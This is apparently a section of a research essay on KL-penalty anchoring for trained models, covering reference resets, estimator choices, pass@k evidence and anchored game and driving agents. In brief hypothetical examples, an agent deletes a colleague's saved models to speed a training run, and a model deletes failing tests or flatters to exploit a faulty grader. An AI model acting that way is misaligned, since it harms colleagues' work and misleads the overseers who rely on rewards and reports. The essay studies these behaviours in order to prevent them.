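Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference after each stage of training. The penalty can then be strong, because no single stage has to move the model far from its reference. A strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference, where the training signal is still good, and the small gains from each stage accumulate.

If every stage reached its optimum, the shortfall in reward after t stages would be at most

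β · ln C / t

With C = 6 and β = 1, a hundred stages bring the shortfall below 0.02 points. With C = 1,000,000, a hundred stages guarantee only that the shortfall is at most 0.14 points, and lowering that bound to 0.014 takes a thousand stages. Coverage would also improve at every stage instead of collapsing.

Real training never reaches the optimum exactly, so the main theorem allows for error. If each stage ends close enough to its target, the shortfall after T stages is at most β · ln(2C)/T. For most prompts, every model along the way also gives a best reply at least half as often as the base model did.

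The theorem requires each stage to end very close to its optimum. For C = 6 and a hundred stages, the gap must be within about 0.00000005 nats, and the theorem then protects coverage on at least 79% of prompts. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four training steps in what corresponds to a stage, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why resets help than as a guarantee for any existing recipe.

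The full guarantees on samples and training steps also assume that the model learns only a linear layer on top of features fixed by pretraining, and that the reward is a linear function of the same features. The theory treats a whole reply as one unit and covers single replies, not agents that act over many steps. The proof of coverage collapse applies to a problem constructed for the proof. Huang and colleagues expect the same failure in more complex settings, but the proof does not establish how often it happens when developers train large language models.

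Resetting the reference makes models far from the original reachable by loosening the tie to it. In theory, resets do not find a better model at the same distance from the original. By the formula for a chained reference, a hundred stages at β = 1 end where one run tied to the original at β = 0.01 would end, if that run ever got there. A developer who insists on a fixed anchor may therefore be limited in two ways, since a strong tie caps the reward and a weak tie can make training much slower. Consistent with this, Ackermann and colleagues found in their experiments that resetting the reference worked better than keeping the original one and gradually lowering β.

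### What developers have done in practice

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a similar approach in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), using a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on roughly 136,000 problems with answers that software can check.

Although the KL coefficient was only 0.0001, the penalty came to dominate the training objective as the model moved away from its reference, and updates shrank. DeepSeek had reset R1-Zero's reference on a fixed schedule, but NVIDIA's team reset theirs when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving. Each of NVIDIA's "hard resets" also cleared the state the optimiser had accumulated from earlier steps.

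Over eight successive runs, average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The detailed results give slightly different figures, such as 15.7% for mathematics. The clearest evidence that the resets helped comes from the start. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its competitive programming score dropped sharply, but after a hard reset with otherwise identical settings, scores kept improving.

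That comparison can't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimiser. Later runs also changed the data, the rewards and the length of the replies, so the total gains should be credited to the whole recipe. In *Scaling Up RL*, the model trained without a penalty quickly settled on a narrow set of replies and had little left to explore. Even the tiny coefficient slowed this down, which is a reason to keep some penalty.

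Other developers have removed the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that developers dropped it from many recipes for reasoning models to speed up learning, and are now dropping it from recipes for agents. Zhipu AI removed it from GLM-5 "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a separate reference model. While training an agent to work in a computer terminal, Lambert's own group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

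Lambert gives two reasons for the shift. First, rewards that software can verify are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, so a penalty has less to protect against. Second, the instabilities in agents have a different source. During long tasks, the copy of the model that generates actions diverges from the copy being trained, and developers now focus on limiting that divergence. In the terminal experiments, instability did not appear in tasks of fewer than five turns and grew once a task passed ten.

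The Kimi recipes are more constrained than this suggests. Huang and colleagues point out that Kimi K2's training objective compares the new model with the version that generated the current batch of replies, which implicitly keeps the two close. This is a chained reference that changes with each batch, so it stabilises training but does nothing to keep the model near the original base model.

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty for its V3.2 model but found that the best strength varied by subject, and that a weak penalty or none at all could work better in mathematics.

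All these developers chose their settings for scores and stability. Their results show that a penalty toward an early model noticeably reduces capability, even at coefficients far too small to meaningfully limit bad behaviour. None of these comparisons measured what the removed penalty might have preserved in the models' behaviour.

### How the penalty is computed

Some of the apparent cost of an anchor may come from the way software implements it. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compare common ways to estimate the reverse KL from sampled replies. For each token, let ρ be the reference model's probability divided by the new model's. The two usual estimates are

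K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

Both estimators give the correct KL divergence on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, not its value. That gradient depends on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly.

| Estimate and placement | Gradient it produces on average | Effect on training |
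|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | That of the intended reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a forward KL at each token | Stable |

Putting the K1 estimator of KL divergence in the loss applies no penalty on average. Its gradient is just that of the new model's own log-probabilities, which averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. A developer who used this setting would see a KL term in the code, but the term would only add noise to the gradient.

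GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek used for R1, popularized using K3 in the loss. This trains stably, but Shah and colleagues show that it pushes the model as a forward KL would at each token. A developer who chose an anchor to prevent new bad habits could therefore unknowingly get protection mainly against narrowing.

The choice between K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss also affects capability. Shah and colleagues trained two models on competition mathematics with β = 0.05. For Qwen2.5-7B, K1 in the reward scored 6% higher than K3 in the loss on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training had not covered. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Part of the difference could come from regularization strength, because the same β may constrain a model more in one version than in the other. Raising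 β lowered performance in both versions.

When the copy of the model that generated replies lagged well behind the copy in training, both stable versions of the penalty, with β = 0.005, prevented failures that occurred without any penalty. DeepSeek found a related problem with V3.2, where K3 can put very large weight on tokens that the new model rates as far less likely than the reference does, and it added a correction for the difference between the generating and training copies.

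These findings make older measurements of how much an anchor reduces capability hard to interpret. An experiment that found a loss of capability under a KL penalty tested only one estimate in one position, and another version might have reduced capability less.

### A penalty compared with keeping the original text

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) compares a KL penalty toward a true base model with continued training on text like the base model's own, which needs no anchor model.

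They first trained a model with 0.76 billion parameters to predict text, ending with midtraining, a phase on selected, higher-quality documents. They then trained it on mathematics with 12,000 updates of reinforcement learning. In some runs, between 0.2% and 5% of the training tokens came from similar midtraining documents, which included web pages, code and worked reasoning. Other runs used no such documents but penalised distance from the frozen base model, with β set to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.

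Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at predicting held-out midtraining text, by 0.074 nats per token. A stronger penalty reduced this kind of damage, but the strongest one also substantially lowered math performance. Mixing documents into training avoided that trade-off. With 5% documents, the model predicted held-out text better than the base model by 0.147 nats per token, and its math accuracy was 23.9%, compared with 24.8% without documents. All five mixtures scored higher on a broad knowledge test than any run with a penalty.

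The penalty's weaker settings gave better accuracy in programming, and its strongest gave the best chance of solving a programming problem within many attempts. But no setting matched mixing on mathematics, text prediction and general knowledge together.

The comparison was not quite even. The runs with documents had extra text to learn from, which explains how they could predict such text better than the base model did. The penalty applied only to mathematical replies, while the documents covered many subjects, and Azarbal and colleagues found that a penalty works better on examples of the behaviour it should protect. Song and colleagues also used K3 in the loss, which did less well in tests by Shah and colleagues. A KL penalty measured on the midtraining documents, or computed in another way, might have narrowed the gap.

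Mixing also helped the models learn the next skill. When Song and colleagues then trained several of them in programming, the model whose mathematics training had included 5% documents reached 32.7% on one set of problems, compared with 29.8% for a model that had seen the extra documents only before reinforcement learning. This matters as much as the first result for a line of models that keeps acquiring skills.

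For language and knowledge, keeping the old text in training seems to reduce capability less than staying close to the old model does. The experiment did not test honesty or any other aspect of conduct.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Whether learning a skill takes 2 nats or 60 depends on how often the base model already produces what later training rewards. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliably give answers it could already give occasionally. Others think it can add abilities that the base model did not have.

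The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Yang Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning can improve pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k, so the base model solves more problems when both models get enough attempts. This held across several training methods, model families and subjects.

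Zhou's experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad mathematics shows the pattern. One variant in the table replaced the reward on some prompts with a KL penalty toward the base model.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| With a penalty on selected prompts | 29.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |

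Ordinary reinforcement learning more than doubled the success rate on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts the trained model did slightly worse than the base model. The gap was less than a percentage point, so this experiment is better evidence that training added little capability than that it removed a lot.

Zhou attributes the losses to problems the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples eight replies per prompt, 92% of the groups of eight contain no correct reply and so give the model no signal to keep its rare solution. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make its replies less varied overall. The paper's counts of lost problems also suggest this explanation, but they are hard to reconcile, with 654 lost among the rarely solved problems and only 201 among all problems.

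The selective penalty, applied wherever the base model had failed all eight trial attempts, improved results at every number of attempts. In a single run, a weaker penalty on every prompt lowered first-attempt accuracy from 25.0% to 23.8% but raised 256-attempt accuracy from 68.4% to 70.3%. An anchor can therefore preserve capability as well as reduce it. This is consistent with the theorem of Huang and colleagues, which concerns runs that require nearly the best possible reward. A developer who accepts slightly lower first-attempt accuracy can use a penalty strong enough to preserve rare solutions.

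Some of NVIDIA's results also look like sharpening. Much of the improvement on easy logic puzzles came from learning to put the answer inside the requested tags, because the starting model had used a different format. On several of the hardest kinds of puzzle, the model often made no real progress, and the team suspected that it lacked the necessary skills or knowledge. *Scaling Up RL* reports average single-attempt scores, so it doesn't show whether the starting model could have found the other new solutions with enough tries.

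The best evidence here for new abilities comes from another experiment by Song and colleagues. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on worked solutions to logic puzzles, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that combined the same reasoning steps in new ways. Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model solved none of the largest test puzzles in 16 attempts at each. Afterwards it solved 36% of them within 16 attempts, although its training had included only smaller puzzles.

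Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that the earlier model would have solved such a puzzle one time in ten thousand. This makes the dispute hard to settle in general, because an ability that seems new after 16 samples might have shown up in the earlier model if someone had sampled a million replies. Huang and colleagues treat it as an open question when post-training can do more than amplify what a base model already does, and they list work on prolonged training among the attempts to answer it.

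The minimum-KL formula depends only on the base model's success rate, so it applies whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or sharpens existing ones. A problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts takes at least 4.7 nats to solve 90% of the time. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens, most of its gains come on problems that the base model already solves at rates like this. A KL coefficient of about 0.1 would then allow nearly all of those gains, and a fixed anchor would reduce capability only slightly within one generation.

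Even if reinforcement learning adds little, a fixed anchor would still significantly limit capability across a whole line of models. Later generations would have to gain their abilities from larger networks, newer text or better teachers, and the anchor penalises those gains too.

If reinforcement learning does add abilities, a fixed anchor would limit capability sooner. Each generation would succeed at tasks on which the original base model almost never does, and this gap would compound with every step of a long task. Developers would then have to lower β until the anchor no longer usefully limited bad behaviour, or accept a model that falls behind its unanchored competitors.

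Developers could estimate the minimum KL divergence from the anchor that a particular skill requires before training, by sampling the frozen model many times on tasks that need the skill. If the model succeeds even occasionally, they can calculate the minimum from its success rate. If it fails 10,000 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, so reaching 90% would take at least 7 nats. They could not tell from sampling alone whether the true minimum was 7 nats or 70.

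## Can an agent anchored to human behaviour outperform humans?

In several games, agents anchored to a frozen model of human play have outperformed most of their human opponents. They are the closest working precedents for the proposal, because researchers kept the same human-trained model fixed while using search or reinforcement learning to make the agents stronger.

### Searching for strong moves near human ones

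A model that only imitates people usually plays worse than they do. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) gives the example of Maia, a chess program that imitates players at different levels. Its strongest version learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays below their level except in very fast games, probably because strong players plan ahead and Maia picks its moves without searching.

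Their method, piKL, adds the search and penalises departures from the imitation model. Each simulated player maximises

expected score − λ · KL( π ‖ τ )

where τ is the frozen imitation policy, which they call the anchor policy, and λ has the role of β. If the other players' behaviour were fixed, the solution would be the familiar one, with the anchor's probability for each action multiplied by exp(score/λ). But the other players respond too. The algorithm therefore repeats the calculation for all of them until their average policies settle near an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

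The main test was no-press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They need each other's military support but can't exchange messages, and they reveal their orders simultaneously. On each turn, piKL considered up to 30 likely actions per player. The table shows scores for four anchor strengths in games against six copies of the imitation policy.

| λ | Accuracy in predicting human orders | Score |
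|---|---|---|
| Infinite (pure imitation) | High | Low |
| 0.1 | About the same as imitation | 1.4 times imitation's |
| 0.001 | About 6% better than search without a penalty | About 5% better than search without a penalty |
| 0 (search without a penalty) | Low | High |

At λ = 0.1, the agent became much stronger with no measurable loss of human likeness. With a weaker anchor (λ = 0.001), it outperformed unrestricted search, probably because the penalty also applied to the simulated opponents and made them more like real opponents.

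Chess and Go gave similar results. Jacob and colleagues used a standard search method that implicitly penalises distance from the human policy. With some settings, the search won more than 90% of games against the imitation model and also predicted human moves better than that model did. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, prediction accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% at the best setting, but fell to 52.4% when the penalty was too weak.

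An agent anchored to human play can become much stronger without making strange moves. Suppose a game has 40 decisions between two moves, and people choose the better one 60% of the time. An agent that chooses it 90% of the time averages 4 mistakes per game instead of 16. Its divergence from human play is only 0.23 nats per decision, or about 9 nats per game, and it only makes moves that people often make.

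### A self-play loop with a fixed human anchor

piKL used the anchor only while choosing moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built it into self-play, in which an agent learns from games against copies of itself. They trained the anchor on about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of the better half of players. Their agent, Diplodocus, then learned in a loop:

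1. A proposal network suggests plausible actions for all seven players.
2. A version of piKL finds an approximate equilibrium among those actions, penalising each player's distance from the human anchor.
3. The copies play on, and training updates the proposal network to match the equilibrium and a second network to predict the final scores.
4. The loop repeats with the updated networks and the same anchor.

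This version of piKL draws λ at random rather than fixing it. A player with a higher λ sticks more closely to human habits and pursues points less. When choosing moves, Diplodocus modelled the players with values from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it used 0.0001 for its own move. At that value, a gain of just 0.001 in expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000. The anchor therefore barely restricted the agent's final choice, and mainly affected its predictions of other players' behaviour and the situations it encountered in training.

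Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The table ranks the agents among the 43 participants who played at least five games, using a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength.

| Agent | Role of human data in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
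| Diplodocus-High | Fixed anchor, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Fixed anchor, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Opponents imitate people, no penalty on the agent itself | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, at nearly three standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least as well as the experts who took part.

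DORA learned to play the full game of Diplomacy well against copies of itself, and the same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version without any human data. Its poor result came in games with people, where it misjudged how others would react. Three expert players who reviewed games without knowing which agent was which criticised DORA for starting needless fights and provoking too many neighbours at once. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, though they disagreed about which, and one thought Diplodocus-Low very weak.

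### Starting from human play is not enough

Training a model on human data first may not keep it close to human behaviour without a continuing penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this with DNVI, an agent that began self-play from networks trained on human games but had no penalty afterwards. They measured how often each agent's most likely orders matched those in about 630 human games that the anchor had not seen. DNVI drifted away from human play as training went on, as DORA did. Diplodocus-High, which was trained with the penalty, continued to match human orders at a high rate while its score improved.

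The drift also affected results. In games among a varied set of AI agents, DNVI averaged 15%, little better than DORA's 13%, while the two Diplodocus agents averaged 28% and 29%. A variant of DNVI that never used its updated proposal network during self-play scored 20%. Without the updated network, the simulated players kept choosing from human-like moves.

This comparison changes the penalty but not the starting point, unlike the experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Roe and colleagues. DNVI and Diplodocus both started from human play and then kept training from their latest versions, but only Diplodocus was penalized for moving away from the original human-trained model. The result suggests that a fixed reference can limit drift without repeated restarts, at least within one training run.

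### Anchors as a guide to exploration

AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a human anchor to help it find strategies it was unlikely to discover by chance. It had no need to cooperate with anyone, because its matches have two players and one winner. StarCraft offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain that an agent which has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to stumble on the long sequence of actions that makes aircraft useful.

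AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then trained with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty that discouraged it from diverging from this imitation policy. The table shows how each use of human data affected AlphaStar's strength in a simplified test. Elo is a rating system for games in which a larger gap between two players' ratings means the higher-rated player should win more often.

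| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty toward the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty added only 84 points to imitation, enough to win about 62% of games against the agent trained only by imitation. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the agent trained without it. These tests used one map, one match-up and a limited amount of training, so the penalty's benefit might shrink with more computation. In the full system, the agent trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of human players, and the finished agents ranked above 99.8%.

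The anchor may also have discouraged AlphaStar from exploiting its controls. The agent could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, but Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to use this advantage, and they attribute this to its human training. A developer would want this kind of restraint from an anchor, though the evidence is a professional player's assessment rather than a controlled test.

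AlphaGo Zero shows that an agent can become strong without a human anchor. The original AlphaGo started from human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from self-play alone and became superhuman. Jacob and colleagues note that people often find the play of such agents hard to understand, even when they can query the program for its analysis. An anchor might have made AlphaGo Zero's moves easier to follow, but only winning counts in Go.

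More recently, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026), in *Faynt*, trained agents for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee on about 840,000 human replays, then with reinforcement learning. A second reinforcement learning run continued from the end of the first but kept the original supervised model, trained on the human replays, as its reference. They cut the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.003, which made the penalty for diverging from that model about 33 times weaker.

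The smaller of the two Faynt models won 240 of 244 games against fourteen other programs when both sides played the same character. Those programs had built-in reaction delays and Faynt did not, so the penalty can't be the only reason it won.

### Self-driving with 30 minutes of human data

Driving depends on habits that other drivers expect, as well as on rules. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how much human driving data an anchor needs. They trained a small imitation policy on recordings of expert drivers, froze it as the anchor, then trained a new policy by self-play in a simulator. The new policy received a reward of one for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road. A forward KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.075, kept the new policy close to the anchor in the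 situations the new policy reached.

The table shows results when one simulated car drove among recorded human traffic. A trip is clean if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training | Clean trips | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute anchor alone | 37.1% | – | – |
| Imitation of 52 days of driving | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play, no anchor | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
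| Self-play, 10-minute anchor | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, 30-minute anchor | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, 30-hour anchor | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human data, the anchor reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, and the remaining ones were less severe. Without an anchor, the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of at-fault collisions, compared with 2.0% in the anchored runs that Cornelisse and colleagues analysed.

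The trained policy was also far better than its anchor, which completed barely a third of its trips cleanly. An anchor that makes small errors at every step can fail most long trips and still contain useful information about how people drive. The reward can correct these errors because they lead to collisions, while the penalty preserves habits that the reward doesn't measure. Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how this correction happens.

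Without the penalty, the policy learned to reach its destination but moved further from human driving throughout training. It also drove very fast and squeezed through narrow gaps. Anchored cars kept larger distances and yielded more often, but took 6.4 seconds per trip on average instead of 3.8. They also left the road more often, and the weak 10-minute anchor lowered the share of clean trips.

These results don't show that the policy drives better than people, because the recorded cars couldn't react to it and Cornelisse and colleagues did not measure human drivers on the same test. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, even the best anchored policies caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. The system also used human data beyond the 30 minutes, taking its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With only ten scenes, the at-fault collision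 rate was about 14%.

### When an anchor helps and when it only limits

A human anchor is most useful when several solutions earn the same reward in training but only one works with people. Suppose two copies of an agent meet in a corridor and earn one point if they pass safely. They can do this by both keeping left or both keeping right, but 99% of people keep right. Always keeping left has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from human behaviour, while always keeping right has a divergence of 0.01 nats. Even a tiny penalty on this divergence makes keeping right score higher, and the agents still earn the full reward.

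If keeping left earned the copies 0.05 points more, λ would have to be above about 0.011 to preserve the human convention. The higher score would be misleading, because an agent that keeps left would get past only 1% of people. Self-play can't reveal this, so the anchor adds information that the reward lacks.

When the rules fully define success, the anchor adds no such information. Jacob and colleagues prove that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, piKL comes close to optimal play, but the upper bound on its error grows with λ. With enough training, an agent without an anchor should be at least as strong. AlphaStar shows that this can require a great deal of training, so an anchor can still help when good strategies are hard to find.

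AI research and other work by AI agents contain both kinds of task. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whoever wrote it, and a program can be faster even if no engineer would have thought of it. On tasks like these, an anchor might help a model find its first solutions, but it would later limit the model's capability, as already described.

But an agent that does research also has to interpret vague requests, judge when to ask permission, and explain its results. Suppose a developer asks it to speed up a training run, and it frees disk space by deleting a colleague's saved models. A test of speed would reward this, although most engineers would know not to do it. An anchor trained on how engineers work could discourage the deletion without slowing the training run.

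This benefit may become more important as models work mainly with other models. Their training would then resemble self-play, in which copies of a model can develop conventions that work well between models but badly with people. Reward might not drop when this happens, since it would come from tasks that the models complete among themselves.

### How far the precedents reach

All these agents chose from much narrower sets of actions than a language model does. A unit in Diplomacy has 26 legal orders on average, and the simulated car chose among about 330,000 combinations of small movements and turns. Nearly every useful action was one that people sometimes take. A human-trained base model may almost never write a given new mathematical proof, so an agent could have to diverge much further from the anchor to reach it.

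The experiments also cover only one generation. The agents did not design successors, and the rules of each game stayed the same, so the anchor did not go out of date. Janati and colleagues came closest to testing a second generation when they reused the reference in another run, but both runs trained agents for the same game.

The anchors were trained on more selective data than a raw base model would be. Bakhtin and colleagues used data from the better half of Diplomacy players, Vinyals and colleagues used data from the top 22% of StarCraft players, and the driving data came from experts. These results therefore support anchoring to selected examples of good performance more than anchoring to whatever people happened to write.

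The anchors mainly preserved conventions, which are not the same as good values. Diplomacy players often turn on their allies, so a faithful model of human play includes betrayal. In the driving study, the reward penalised collisions directly, and the anchor mostly affected how the car avoided them. No-press Diplomacy doesn't allow messages, so its results can't show whether an anchor would make an agent more honest.

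## Which designs keep an anchor while letting capability grow?

The Diplomacy and driving agents became strong mainly by choosing better among actions that people already take. A language model whose new skills lie further from human text needs an anchor that constrains it less, or only in some places. Several designs offer this, but each gives up some protection.

### Two references at once

Developers can penalise distance from both the original model and the predecessor, with a separate weight for each:

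E[ r ] − β_0 · KL( π_n ‖ π_0 ) − β_1 · KL( π_n ‖ π_(n−1) )

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, show that this is equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the two models. If a = β_0/(β_0 + β_1) is the original's share of the total weight, the optimum is

π_n ∝ π_0^a · π_(n−1)^(1−a) · exp( r/(β_0 + β_1) )

To see where a line of such models ends up, take two replies whose rewards differ by d. Let L_n be the change in their log odds between the original model and generation n. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

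L_n = (1 − a) · L_(n−1) + d/(β_0 + β_1)

Each generation keeps a fraction 1 − a of the shift it inherits and adds a fixed amount. The shift stops growing when L_n equals L_(n−1), which happens at d/β_0. Starting from zero,

L_n = (d/β_0) · [ 1 − (1 − a)^n ]

A model tied only to the original at β_0 also shifts by d/β_0. If the reward stays the same, successive generations therefore converge to the optimum for the original anchor alone, and β_1 affects only how quickly they reach it.

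With β_0 = 0.5 and β_1 = 1.5, a is 0.25, so each generation closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The table uses the earlier example of a model that deletes a failing test once in 10,000 repairs, with a grader that scores each deletion one point too high.

| Generation | Both references | Original only (β = 0.5) | Predecessor only (β = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016% | 0.074% | 0.019% |
| 5 | 0.046% | 0.074% | 0.28% |
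| 10 | 0.066% | 0.074% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 0.073% | 0.074% | 98% |

If rewards change between generations, a mistake in one generation's reward loses a quarter of its remaining effect with each new generation, so about a tenth remains after eight. With the original anchor alone, the mistake would disappear as soon as developers corrected it. The odds of one reply against another still change by at most a factor of exp(R/β_0), even if developers also change β_1.

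*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) studies the same objective for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and calls the fixed reference a magnet. It proves that each step multiplies the distance to the limit by at most 1/(1 + β_0/β_1), which is 0.75 here. In a game, each player's rewards change as the other adapts, so the proof requires a larger β_1 when β_0 is smaller.

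Experiments on games suggest that it is worth keeping a magnet, a policy that training is regularized toward. In *Configurable Mirror Descent* (2024), using the initial policy as the magnet slightly slowed learning in single-agent and cooperative tasks, but training on Battleship eventually diverged without it. The convergence guarantees depend on leaving the magnet unchanged. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), there appear to be no convergence results for a magnet that developers replace or gradually weaken.

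Adding the predecessor therefore does not raise the limit that the original anchor sets on capability. But it may help a model reach that limit, because each generation has to move only a short way. Huang and colleagues' theory suggests that training is less likely to lose rare good replies when a strong penalty keeps the model close to a nearby reference.

He and colleagues tested the objective within single training runs, using the current model as the second reference. On a helpfulness test, a model trained with both penalties beat the starting model in 88.4% of comparisons. A model with ordinary training, which penalises distance from the starting model and clips large updates, beat it in 80.9%.

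Part of such gains may come from a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. In one set of tests, He and colleagues fixed the total penalty weight at 0.05 and varied the original's share of it. By the formula, a share of one tenth should lead to the same end point as a penalty of 0.005 toward the original alone. Lowering the share raised scores and lengthened replies. With a share of zero, replies became needlessly long, and 8% lacked the end-of-reply marker.

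### A KL budget for the whole line

Developers could instead cap every generation's divergence from the original at K nats. The best model within the cap has the form π_0 · exp(r/β)/Z, with β as small as the cap allows. Unlike a penalty with a fixed β, a cap does not allow more divergence if someone multiplies all the rewards by ten.

Developers have to measure each model's distance from the original, rather than from its predecessor. In the earlier example of a normal distribution whose average always moves the same way, ten steps of 2 nats each would take a model 200 nats from the original. If developers instead cap the distance from the original and raise that cap by 2 nats each generation, the tenth model can be at most 20 nats away. Even 20 nats would let a model always give a reply that had a probability of 1 in 485 million under the original.

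If the cap on divergence from the original base model never rises, successive generations eventually use it up. Raising the success rate at a task from 1 in 1,000 to 90% takes at least 5.9 nats, and these amounts add up when one reply needs several independent skills. A cap of 20 nats allows three such skills but not four. After that, a model can gain a skill only by giving something up. Training keeps whatever adds the most reward per nat, which may include a bad habit that happens to raise the reward.

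The safe budget also depends on the quality of the reward model. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the true scores of first-round models fell below zero beyond about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original kept positive scores at similar distances because the reward models had improved. Developers could therefore raise the budget when they have evidence of a better reward model, instead of on a fixed schedule.

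A KL budget also ties developers to one original model. If they replace an outdated anchor, they can't bound the total drift by adding the divergence measured from the old anchor to that measured from the new one, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

### Anchoring only on chosen prompts

A strong penalty for diverging from the original base model could apply only to prompts that involve values, such as requests for advice, moral dilemmas and questions about the model's own work. Proofs and programs that software can check would carry no penalty, so the model could learn new skills there freely. Azarbal and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a penalty mainly protects behaviour on prompts similar to those it covers.

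Someone also has to choose the prompts, and many tasks require both skill and judgement. For example, an agent asked to speed up a training run could delete a colleague's saved models.

Small errors in sorting the prompts can matter. In the weak poem example, a faulty reward raised flattery from 1% to 2.7% of replies at β = 1. If a classifier wrongly exempts 2% of the prompts from the penalty, the optimal policy flatters every time on those prompts, and the overall rate rises to 4.6%. If an earlier model does the sorting, its own drift can affect which prompts the penalty covers.

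Zhou tested a selective penalty, called per-problem base anchoring, on olympiad mathematics. If the frozen base model fails a test of eight attempts at a problem, training on that problem ignores the reward and only penalises distance from the base model. On all other problems, the new model trains on the reward as usual, with no penalty. Repeating the test every 100 steps adds just 1% to the number of replies that models generate.

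The penalty reduced the number of problems that the base model could solve but the trained model could not. Zhou's count fell from 654 to 91 among rarely solved problems and from 201 to 73 among all problems, though the two sets of counts are hard to reconcile.

The choice of problems seems to matter, judging by single runs of several alternatives.

| Treatment of problems | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
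|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| Penalty on a random 70% of problems | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Problems that failed the test left out of training | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Penalty on problems that failed the test | 28.8% | 73.2% |

Eight attempts are often too few to distinguish problems the base model rarely solves from those it never solves. With 32 attempts, the share of problems subject to the penalty fell from 70% to 53%, and first-attempt accuracy rose to 29.5%.

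Over many generations, however, this rule would hold back new abilities. It removes the reward for problems that the original model never solves, which are the ones later models most need to improve on. Zhou describes the method as a way to preserve abilities, not to add them. Developers could instead lift the penalty on a problem once the current model solves it reliably and software has confirmed the answers. The penalty would remain where software can't check the answers, which includes most questions of conduct.

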